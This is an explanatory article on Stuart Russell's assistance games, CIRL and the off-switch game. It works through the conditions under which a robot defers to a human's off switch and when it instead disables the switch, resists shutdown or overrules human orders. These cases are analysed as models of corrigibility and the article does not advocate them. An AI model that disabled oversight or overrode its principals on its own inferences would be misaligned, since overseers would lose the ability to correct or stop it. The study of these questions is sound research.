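# The assumptions behind Stuart Russell's assistance games and off-switch game, and which of them can be relaxed

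## What are assistance games and the off-switch game, and what do they assume?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. The person's preferences determine the payoff that both receive, and the machine has to work out those preferences from what the person does. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the model with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. They called their first version, from 2016, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The off-switch game is a much smaller, related model that covers only a robot's decision whether to let a human switch it off.

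The proposal is a reaction to the usual way of building AI systems, in which designers write down an objective and the machine optimizes it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model and considers it a mistake, because outside artificial settings such as board games, people can hardly ever state their objectives completely and correctly. In an example from his textbook, a vacuum robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to keep dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. A fixed objective also gives a machine an incentive to avoid being turned off. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't fetch it once it is off, so staying on is useful for that task, as it is for nearly any other. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and it doesn't assume that the machine has a survival instinct.

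Assistance games are meant to address both problems at once. The theorems behind them are short and fairly easy to follow, but they assume a lot about the person, the machine and how the two interact.

### Utility, reward and learning from behaviour

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it had a utility function and maximized its expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. One condition is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is completeness, which means that given any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Completeness is easy to overlook because representing preferences with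 a single utility number already assumes it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states this explicitly for an assistance game in which the human has one scalar utility.

A reward function breaks utility into steps. It assigns a number to each move from one situation to the next, and the value of a whole course of events is the sum of those numbers, often with later ones counting for less. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of backgammon, where the reward is zero until the game ends and then between −192 and +192. The utility of a position in the middle of the game is much more complicated, since it averages over all the dice rolls still to come. Adding up rewards this way also assumes what economists call stationary preferences.

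A Markov decision process is the usual model of choice over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. When the agent sees only part of the state, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

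Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this problem. The algorithm observes someone's behaviour, assumes it is optimal or nearly so, and looks for the reward function that the person is optimizing. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning can infer that she values coffee. This is close to what Russell needs, but it has two problems. First, the robot's objective has to remain the owner's reward, so that it tries to get coffee for her and not for itself. Second, and harder to fix, the standard method assumes that the owner acts as if nobody were watching. An owner who wants a useful robot would teach it, for example by showing it where the spare coffee is and explaining what to do when the pot has been on the hotplate too long.

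In an ordinary Markov decision process, a robot that is uncertain about the reward function behaves as if it were certain of the average reward. Suppose it gives equal odds to coffee being worth +10 and coffee being worth −2. It will make coffee, just as it would if it were certain that coffee was worth +4, because it can average over its uncertainty before it starts planning. This no longer works if the robot can learn more about the reward before it commits itself, because it can then make coffee in the first case and not make it in the second. Most of the distinctive results of assistance games depend on the robot being able to learn about the reward in this way.

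### Three principles and the game built on them

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) condenses the proposal into three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about those preferences is human behaviour.

In Russell's principles, preferences are over complete futures, including risky ones, and cover anything the person cares about. Behaviour includes choices, commands and requests, as well as inaction, artifacts and social structures. The machine has no purpose of its own, so it has no reason to protect itself except when doing so serves the person.

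CIRL puts the principles into mathematical form. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a human H and a robot R with these parts:

- a set of world states $s$, which both players see;
- a set of actions $a^H$ for the human and another set $a^R$ for the robot;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which gives the probability of the next state;
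- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters $\theta$, where the true $\theta$ stays the same for the whole game and only the human sees it;
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, whose value both players receive;
- a prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ over starting states and reward parameters, which both players know;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

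The starting state and $\theta$ are drawn at random from the prior, and the human learns $\theta$. In each round both players look at the current state, choose their actions, collect the same reward and see what the other did. An optimal policy pair is a pair of strategies, one for the human and one for the robot, that maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards. An optimal robot needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$, which makes these games considerably easier to solve than general games with hidden information.

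Russell says that the human "knows" $\theta$ only in the sense that she acts as if she did. This is his answer to the objection that she could simply program $\theta$ into the robot. English speakers know the difference between the sounds of "cat" and "cut" in the same sense, though very few could write down the acoustic rule.

The shared prior makes the robot's initial probabilities the true ones, since chance draws $\theta$ from the same distribution. It also lets the human keep track of what the robot believes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also assumes that both players know the prior, so for any given human policy either player can calculate the robot's current belief. The human can then choose her actions partly for their effect on that belief.

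Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human can make either two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$. At the start, the robot knows only that $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. It learns nothing more after the human moves, so the averaging shortcut applies again and the robot acts on the mean of its updated belief about $\theta$. It makes 90 staples if that mean is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

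A human with $\theta = 0.49$ likes staples very slightly better than paperclips. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, one of each is worth 1.00, and two paperclips are worth 0.98. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples. The robot then concludes that $\theta$ is below one half, puts the mean at 0.25 and produces 90 staples, worth 45.90 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot concludes that she is close to indifferent and produces 50 of each, worth 50.00, for a total of 51.00. Russell gives the same two totals in his 2019 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*.

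In the optimal solution she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.446 to 0.554. If she signals staples, she ends up with 92 staples, worth $92(1-\theta)$. If she signals indifference, she ends up with 51 of each item, worth 51 whatever $\theta$ is. The two are equal at $\theta = 41/92$, which gives the lower bound, and the same calculation for paperclips gives the upper bound of 51/92. A human who acted as if she were alone would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 1/2.

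So inverse reinforcement learning can be wrong to assume that people demonstrate a task by doing it as well as they can, even when the person is perfectly rational. The example shows this, but it somewhat overstates how much teaching helps. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the total payoff is 51.50 if the robot ignores the human, 69.00 if it watches a human who acts as if alone, and 69.27 if she teaches, so nearly all the benefit comes from watching. Teaching helps when the human is close to indifferent and the robot would otherwise infer too much from a slight preference.

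Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer advantage for teaching in a simulated navigation task. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid while the robot inferred which places were valuable, and then the robot took over. Demonstrations meant to teach visited several valuable places, whereas "expert" demonstrations went straight to the best one and stayed there. Over 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the teaching demonstrations led to a better estimate of the reward and better performance by the robot. Because the human was simulated, the experiment shows what people could gain by teaching this way but doesn't show whether they do it.

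### The off-switch game

According to the coffee argument, a capable machine will keep people away from its off switch. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to get around this by altering the machine's utility function so that it would accept shutdown. At best, this made the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a positive reason for the machine to leave the switch working.

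The off-switch game has one round. The robot can take an action $a$, which is worth $U_a$ to the human. She knows $U_a$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it, so $U_a$ corresponds to $\theta$ in CIRL. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can wait, telling the human what it proposes to do and letting her decide. Both players receive the following payoffs.

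| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets the robot go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | $U_a$ |
| Act | $U_a$ | $U_a$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Write $\pi(U_a)$ for the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth $U_a$. Waiting then has the expected payoff $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a]$. Without the human, the robot can get either $\mathbb{E}[U_a]$ by acting or 0 by switching off, and it would take the larger. The incentive to defer is the difference:

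$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\}.$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, waiting is the robot's best move. If it is negative, the robot does better by deciding for itself. Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of the two differences, so the same quantity can take this form:

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a],\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U_a(1-\pi(U_a))]\,\}.$$

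The gain from waiting rather than switching off is $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U_a)\,U_a]$, the expected value of the actions that the human lets through. The gain from waiting rather than acting is $\mathbb{E}[-U_a(1-\pi(U_a))]$, the expected harm of the actions that she stops.

Now let the human be rational. She lets the robot go ahead when $U_a$ is zero or more and presses the switch when it is negative. Everything she lets through is then worth at least zero, and everything she stops would have done harm, so

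$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U_a \mid U_a > 0]\Pr(U_a > 0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U_a \mid U_a < 0]\Pr(U_a < 0)\,\}.$$

Neither quantity can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both quantities are above zero and waiting is strictly better. This proves Theorem 1 of the paper. The result holds because the robot learns the sign of $U_a$ from the human's choice before anything irreversible happens, and free information never lowers the expected payoff of a decision-maker who uses it well.

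For example, a robot might be able to rebook its owner's flight. It thinks there is a 0.75 probability that she would like to arrive earlier, which would make the change worth +4 to her, and a 0.25 probability that she has arranged to meet someone on the original flight, which would make it worth −8. Acting at once yields 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, she approves the change in the good case and stops it in the bad case, so waiting yields 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3 on average. The better of the robot's unilateral choices yields 1, so $\Delta$ = 3 − 1 = 2. The other formula also gives 2, the smaller of waiting's gain over switching off (3) and its gain over acting (0.25 × 8 = 2).

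The theorem holds for any robot that isn't certain, but the size of the incentive depends heavily on how confident the robot is. Let $p$ be the probability that the owner wants the change. Then $\Delta$ is the smaller of $4p$ and $8(1-p)$. It peaks at about 2.67 when $p$ is two thirds, where acting and switching off look equally good. It is only 0.08 at $p = 0.99$ and zero at $p = 1$, because a certain robot neither gains nor loses by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern with bell-shaped beliefs about $U_a$. The incentive grows as the robot's belief spreads out and shrinks as its average estimate moves away from zero in either direction. The theorem guarantees only that the incentive is strictly positive, which covers 0.08 as well as 2, and a fairly small disturbance can eliminate a small incentive.

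The theorem also depends on the human's choice being related to $U_a$. If a random event replaced the owner and let the robot go ahead with probability 0.75 whatever the value of $U_a$, the robot would still be switched off one time in four on average. But waiting would yield only 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, which is less than the 1 from acting at once, so $\Delta$ would be −0.25. In general, if the random event lets the action through with probability $q$, waiting yields $q\,\mathbb{E}[U_a]$. This always lies between 0 and $\mathbb{E}[U_a]$, so it can at best equal the better of acting and switching off. The robot defers to the human because she switches it off when the action is bad, so the theorem gives it no reason to leave itself open to random shutdowns such as power cuts.

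Russell also concludes that in some cases the robot is provably beneficial, meaning that the human can expect to do better with it than without it. In the flight example, the owner expects 3 with the robot and would have 0 if it stayed off. Russell's 2022 essay makes the more general claim for assistance games, subject to a condition on the "support and bias" of the robot's prior. The support is the set of possibilities to which the prior gives nonzero probability. If the owner's true preferences lie outside it, the robot will never learn them, however much it watches her.

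Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their one-round game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deliberately simple model that stands in for more complicated situations. They expect the off-switch game's central insight to carry over to situations with many people, many machines, deception and physical coercion. They may well be right, but the theorem covers only the simple model, so it doesn't establish how real machines would behave.

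### What the proofs take for granted

Some of the assumptions stand in the definitions above, while others become visible only in the algebra. Put together, they are:

- The human is rational: she allows an action exactly when it is worth at least zero to her.
- The robot has the right error model: if she does make mistakes, it knows how her choices depend on her preferences.
- $\theta$ is fixed: what she wants stays the same throughout, including in response to what the robot does.
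- The prior is correct and the payoff is common: the robot starts from the true probabilities, and its reward is exactly what she values.
- The human is informed: she knows what she wants and what the proposed action would bring about.
- Questions are free and the robot is Bayesian: waiting costs nothing, and the robot updates by the rules of probability and maximizes expected payoff.
- Her preferences are complete: she can compare any two outcomes, and a single number expresses how good each one is.
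- Strategies are coordinated: the human's policy and the robot's policy fit together as if the two had agreed on them beforehand.
- There is one human and one robot.

The two games don't depend equally on all of these assumptions. The off-switch theorem needs hardly any coordination, because once the robot waits, the human takes the better of two outcomes, whatever she thinks of the robot's strategy. $\theta$ also has little time to change in a game of one round. But the theorem depends completely on the human judging the action correctly, since her judgement is the only thing that makes waiting worthwhile. CIRL runs over many rounds, so $\theta$ has to stay fixed, and its optimal solutions are pairs of policies, so somebody or something has to bring the two players to the same pair.

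Russell acknowledges that some of these assumptions are unrealistic, and describes those behind his guarantees as "reasonable (if not strictly true)". The CIRL paper's method for computing an optimal policy pair assumes that a designer can program both players with a coordinated policy, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". Russell also treats the single human as a starting point, and lists as an open problem how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people, some of whom may be malicious.

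Russell has also questioned the assumption that preferences are fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, calls it unrealistic because preferences change and AI systems can themselves change them. Russell asks whether the machine should help the person as she is in 2022, the person she will be in 2035, or some average of the two. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which he also co-wrote, partly relaxes the assumption by letting $\theta$ differ from round to round. The whole sequence of values must still be set before play begins, so the person's preferences can change during the game, but the machine's actions can't influence them.

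He has said less against the common payoff, presumably because it is a specification for the machine, while most of the other assumptions are claims about people. Russell says assistance games differ from the incentive problems economists study because "we are building one of the agents in order to benefit the other". Critics can fairly question whether engineers can meet this specification, but they can't refute it by observing humans.

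The assumption Russell criticizes most often is that the human is rational. One of his slides, headed "Real(ish) humans", lists limited computing power, emotional states that affect behaviour, and preferences that are inconsistent and depend on memory. His favourite illustration is chess. The loser of a game made a mistake somewhere, and a machine that assumed every move was rational might conclude that she had wanted to lose. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call rationality a strong assumption and, in many situations, an untenable one. Halfway through, they replace the rational human with one who errs at random, but less often when the error would be worse for her.

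## How rational must the human be for the robot to defer?

A robot can have good reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. How many mistakes it can tolerate depends on how unsure it is about what she wants. In the flight example, the change is worth +4 with probability 0.75 and −8 with probability 0.25. Suppose that the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, whichever case is the true one. If the robot waits, it gets the +4 only when she rightly approves the change and the −8 only when she wrongly approves it, so waiting yields

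$$0.75(1-\varepsilon)\times 4 \;-\; 0.25\,\varepsilon\times 8 \;=\; 3-5\varepsilon.$$

Acting at once still yields 1, so $\Delta = 2-5\varepsilon$ and the robot defers as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.4. Even if the owner got a third of these decisions wrong, the robot would do better by asking her than by rebooking on its own.

A more confident robot tolerates far less human error. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, acting yields 3.88 and waiting yields $3.96-4.04\varepsilon$, so the robot defers only if the error rate is below 0.08/4.04, or about 0.02. If the owner errs one time in twenty, a robot that puts the odds at three to one asks her, while a robot that puts them at 99 to one rebooks the flight without asking.

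In general, let $G$ be the benefit of the good case times its probability (3 in the original example) and $L$ the harm of the bad case times its probability (2). The robot defers as long as the human's error rate is no higher than $\min(G, L)/(G + L)$. This limit is at most one half, which it reaches when $G$ and $L$ are equal. The robot then defers to anyone who judges better than a coin toss.

The $\varepsilon$ in these formulas is the robot's estimate of the error rate. A robot that wrongly believes its owner is guessing will bypass her even if she never makes a mistake.

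### A robot that is certain

At the far end of the scale is a robot that knows the action's value exactly. Call this value $u$. The incentive to defer is then $\pi(u)\,u - \max\{u, 0\}$, where $\pi(u)$ is again the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead. Working this out for each sign of $u$ gives

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} -u\,(1-\pi(u)) & \text{if } u \ge 0,\\ u\,\pi(u) & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

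Neither expression can be positive, because waiting only gives the human a chance to stop a good action or allow a bad one by mistake. Unless $u$ is exactly zero, $\Delta$ reaches zero only when she is sure to choose correctly. This is Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper, which states that waiting is optimal for a robot that is certain of $u$ if and only if the human is rational. The printed formula appears to have its two cases swapped, which would make waiting optimal whatever the human did, but the corollary is correct.

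Even with a rational human, a certain robot is only indifferent, so it would lose nothing by disabling the switch either.

### Errors that depend on the stakes

A fixed error rate makes a disastrous mistake as likely as a trivial one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a noisily rational human, also called a Boltzmann human, who errs less often the more an error costs. She lets the robot go ahead with probability

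$$\pi(U_a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U_a/\beta}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how noisy the owner's choices are. She becomes perfectly rational as $\beta$ approaches zero, and her choices become random as it grows without limit. With $\beta = 4$, the owner in the flight example approves the good change 73 percent of the time and the bad one 12 percent of the time. Waiting then yields about 1.95, so the robot still asks her. It stops asking at a $\beta$ of about 13.7, where she would approve 57 percent of good changes and 36 percent of bad ones.

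Theorem 2 of the paper covers beliefs that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The proof uses a standard property of this distribution. For a smooth function $f$ with slope $f'$,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_a f(U_a)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[f(U_a)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(U_a)].$$

Putting $\pi$ in place of $f$ gives the gain from waiting rather than switching off, $\mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi']$. Acting at once is worth $\mu$ on average, so subtracting $\mu$ gives the gain from waiting rather than acting, $-\mu(1-\mathbb{E}[\pi]) + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi']$. The incentive to defer is the smaller of these gains. When $\mu$ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act, and when $\mu$ is negative, its best alternative is to switch off. A single formula covers both cases:

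$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $C$ stands for a correction, in which the human overrides the robot's best guess. The human does this by pressing the switch when the robot expects the action to be good, or by letting the robot go ahead when it expects the action to be bad.

The average slope $\mathbb{E}[\pi']$ measures how much more likely the human becomes to approve an action when it is worth slightly more to her. The formula multiplies this by the variance because her responsiveness is more useful when the robot is more uncertain about the action's value. The other term, $|\mu|\Pr(C)$, is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came equally often but at random. So the robot defers when it expects to gain more from the information in her corrections than it would lose by having its best guess overruled at random. If she tends to approve worse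 actions more readily than better ones, the average slope is negative and deferring is never optimal.

For a noisily rational human, the slope is $\pi(1-\pi)/\beta$. It is small when $\beta$ is large, because her choices then depend little on the action's value. It is also small when she is almost certain to give a particular answer, because the robot then learns little by asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the formula with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch. There is little uncertainty about what the car should do, which is drive safely to school, so $\sigma^2$ is small. The toddler presses buttons more or less at random, so her responsiveness is close to zero and the probability of a correction is high. If the trip has a mean value of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and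 the toddler's $\beta$ is 20, the information term is about 0.01 and the correction term is about 3.78. The expected loss from leaving the decision to her is therefore about 3.76.

With these two models, the condition for deferring turns out to be very simple. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential just shifts its mean, and working this through for the Boltzmann formula shows that $\Delta$ is positive exactly when

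$$\sigma^2 > 2\beta|\mu|.$$

If $\mu$ is zero, this condition holds at every finite noise level, which matches the paper's finding that a robot with no leaning either way always does best to wait. But the condition is very hard to meet for the confident car, whose variance is 1 and $|\mu|$ is 10, so $\beta$ would have to be below 0.05. An adult passenger with a $\beta$ of 1 would stop a trip worth 10 to her less than once in 20,000 times, and the car would still bypass her.

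However, it would gain only about 0.0007 by doing so, compared with 3.76 in the toddler example. Even a tiny penalty for disabling the switch would outweigh that gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention such a penalty as a possible extension but leave it out of their model. The size of a negative $\Delta$ therefore matters as well as its sign, because the robot may have a strong reason to take control or hardly any.

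### Why not make the robot very uncertain?

Since uncertainty favours deferring, designers might be tempted to make robots as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who programs a robot for customers she has never met, but who knows from market research how the value of the action varies between them. Each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of how much they value the action. The designer could make the robot treat this indication as less reliable than it is, which would keep the robot unsure and increase its incentive to defer.

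In the paper's calculations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty is exactly what the evidence warrants. More uncertainty than that makes it more likely to defer but lowers the payoff, which falls faster when the robot has more actions to choose from. This makes sense because the human can veto a poor proposal but can't replace it with a better one that the robot passed over.

A robot with an accurate picture of its own uncertainty may not be uncertain enough to defer to an error-prone customer. The designer can make it defer more often by exaggerating that uncertainty, but the customer then gets a worse assistant.

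### Dropping the bell curve and the Boltzmann formula

Real beliefs and real errors needn't follow either of these formulas. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, do without both. They start from the fact that the human has only two options, so whenever she errs she picks the worse one. They can therefore describe her as a rational player with a random goal, who maximizes her utility with some probability and minimizes it otherwise. Which option is better depends only on the sign of $U_a$, and the robot's choice comes down to five statistics:

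- $p_u^+$, the probability that the action is worth at least zero;
- $e_u^+$, its average value if it is worth at least zero;
- $e_u^-$, its average value if it is worth less than zero;
- $p_r^+$, the probability that the human chooses correctly when the action is worth at least zero;
- $p_r^-$, the probability that she chooses correctly when it is worth less than zero.

Waiting then has the expected payoff

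$$p_u^+\,p_r^+\,e_u^+ \;+\; (1-p_u^+)(1-p_r^-)\,e_u^-.$$

The theorem as printed has $p_r^-$ where $1-p_r^-$ belongs, but the proof has the correct term.

This version is useful because it separates the human's two mistakes. In the flight example, let $\varepsilon^+$ be the probability that the owner refuses a good change and $\varepsilon^-$ the probability that she approves a bad one. Then $\Delta = 2 - 3\varepsilon^+ - 2\varepsilon^-$. If she never approves a bad change, the robot defers to her as long as she refuses fewer than two thirds of the good ones. If she never refuses a good change, asking can't do harm, however many bad ones she approves, because she stops only bad changes.

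The formula multiplies an average error rate by an average payoff, which is correct only if, among good actions and among bad ones, the human's errors don't depend on how much is at stake. Wängberg and colleagues therefore overstate the result slightly when they present it as valid for any belief and any pattern of errors. Suppose that a good change is equally likely to be worth +1 or +7, and that the owner wrongly refuses half of the +1 changes and none of the +7 ones. Good changes are still worth 4 on average and she still gets a quarter of them wrong, so the formula puts their contribution to waiting at 0.75 × 0.75 × 4 = 2.25. The true figure is 2.81, because she only refuses changes that are worth little. A noisily rational human also makes fewer errors when more is at stake, so a calculation from the five statistics underestimates the value of waiting for her decision. Weighting each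 error by the size of the payoff at stake fixes the problem.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) objects that it is counterintuitive to model an irrational person as someone who minimizes her own utility. It instead models a human who has trouble telling nearly equal options apart. But with only two options, a wrong choice loses the same amount of utility whatever caused it, so the objection doesn't change the calculation.

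### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

In the off-switch game, the robot starts out uncertain and can learn only from the human's one decision. A real assistant would get many instructions and could learn from each. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this case with a repeated game. In every round, the robot faces a new set of actions, each described by a list of numerical features. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights are the reward parameter $\theta$. The human knows $\theta$ but makes Boltzmann errors when choosing which action to order. The robot then carries out either that action or a different one.

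A blindly obedient robot always follows the order. An alternative robot estimates $\theta$ from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best according to its estimate. If its model of the human is correct, the best estimate is the mean of its updated belief about $\theta$. A robot that uses this mean never does worse on average than an obedient one, because it can always follow the order.

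A robot that infers the human's preferences behaves identically to one that always obeys if and only if the human is rational. A rational human's order is the best action under every set of preferences $\theta$ that fits her orders so far, so it is also best under their average, and the inferring robot obeys. If she makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns her preferences well enough to recognize those mistakes. In the long run it does what a perfectly rational human would have ordered, even when she orders something else. Milli and colleagues call the extra reward it earns over the obedient robot the autonomy advantage. The more a person errs, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, but it also takes longer to appear, because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

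In the off-switch theorem, a robot defers to an imperfect human because it is uncertain, but in this game its uncertainty disappears as the orders accumulate. It ends up close to the certain robot of Corollary 1, which defers only to someone who never errs. This is good for the human as long as the robot's model is correct, since the robot then overrules only her mistakes. If the model is wrong, the robot can also overrule her when she is right.

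The robot may have the wrong value of $\beta$. Milli and colleagues show that this does no harm if the robot uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the $\theta$ that makes the orders so far most probable. In the Boltzmann model the orders depend only on the ratio $\theta/\beta$, so a wrong $\beta$ scales all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. A wrong $\beta$ can do harm if the robot uses the mean of its updated belief, because $\beta$ also determines how much the orders count relative to its prior. The maximum likelihood result doesn't cover a robot that is wrong about what kind of mistakes people make, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't truly noisily rational.

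Missing features are more serious. For example, an owner might keep telling a cleaning robot to sweep instead of vacuuming while the baby sleeps. If the robot has no feature for noise, it has to attribute these orders to some other feature or treat them as mistakes. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with superfluous features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but they still did better than blind obedience and eventually reached the maximum advantage over it. Designers are therefore better off including too many features than too few.

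Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. Some actions aren't the best choice under any weights. For example, if three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), no choice of weights makes the middle one better than both of the others, so a robot that acts on inferred weights will never carry it out. If people keep ordering such actions, the robot's list of features is probably incomplete. The robot therefore obeys every order for an initial period and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. A maximum likelihood robot with a correct model should nearly always pass this check, so a robot that fails too often goes on obeying.

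With an initial period of ten orders, this robot outperformed the ordinary maximum likelihood robot when features were missing and matched it when none were. But the check detects many missing features more easily than a few. The simulations used ten actions and ten features by default. If one feature is missing, each of the ten actions is typically still the best choice under some weights, so the check wouldn't detect the omission.

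Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. Disobedience can also go wrong in ways their game leaves out. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) describes "safety traps", in which an assistant keeps preventing harm but never gets the human to her goal. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that a machine that refuses an order may be mistaken, and argues that its operators shouldn't always have to accept the refusal.

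## Can the robot learn what people want without knowing how they err?

The robots in the last section could overrule mistaken orders only because they already had a model of how people make mistakes. In the off-switch game and CIRL, the robot is also given such a model instead of learning it. If we drop this assumption, the robot needs other assumptions to learn people's errors along with their preferences, however long it watches them, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two.

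Suppose the owner in the flight example approves nine out of ten changes to an earlier flight. She may want to arrive earlier and answer wrongly one time in ten, or she may want to keep her original flights and answer wrongly nine times in ten. If the robot watches a thousand more decisions, it will know more precisely how often she approves. But both explanations predict the same frequency, so the evidence never favours either.

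Averaging over the possibilities doesn't help either. Suppose a person can approve or refuse a change, and the robot considers four ways she might decide. She might pick what she wants, pick the opposite, always approve, or always refuse. She either wants the change or doesn't, so there are eight combinations. She approves the change in four of them, and wants it in two of those four. A robot that starts with equal probabilities for all eight therefore puts the probability that she wants the change at one half, both before and after she approves it.

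A robot has no reason to defer to the owner in the original flight example if it thinks she is equally likely to be always right or always wrong. It then expects an error rate of 0.5, which is above the limit of 0.4, so it reboots without asking.

### Preferences and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the general result. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of her rationality, biases and mistakes. Even a perfect observer learns only her policy $\pi$. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with that policy if $p(R) = \pi$. Their theorem states that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $(p, R)$ is compatible with $\pi$. The one-line proof uses the planner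 that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

Researchers already knew that inverse reinforcement learning can't determine a reward function completely. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best, so that ambiguity is harmless. An optimal person's behaviour in one environment may also fit several reward functions that really differ, but the robot can in principle rule out the wrong ones by watching her in enough other environments. Watching her in more environments doesn't necessarily help the robot separate her preferences from her errors, because an arbitrary planner can produce any behaviour in each one.

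The robot also can't guarantee low regret by choosing a cautious policy. Regret is the amount by which a policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. Among the possible reward functions, consider one with the largest gap $D$ between the expected rewards of its best and worst policies. Whatever policy the robot chooses, it has some regret $x$ under this reward function and $D - x$ under its negative, because negating the reward swaps the best and worst policies. At least one of these regrets is $D/2$ or more. So if the robot can't rule out any reward function, its worst-case regret is always at least half of the largest possible regret.

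### Why simple explanations don't help

A person who reliably does the opposite of what she wants seems a needlessly strange explanation, and scientists usually prefer simple theories when several fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They find that the following explanations of any policy $\pi$ are all close to the simplest possible:

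- Every outcome is worth 0 to the person, and her planner just returns $\pi$.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. These three pairs add little more than a few lines to a program for $\pi$. A robot that accepted any of them would be a useless or harmful assistant. If it concludes that nothing matters to the person, it may do anything. If it concludes that everything she does is exactly what she wants, it will see no mistakes to help her with, and will believe that the chess player wanted to lose. If it concludes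 that she always does what she wants least, it should stop her from doing whatever she chooses.

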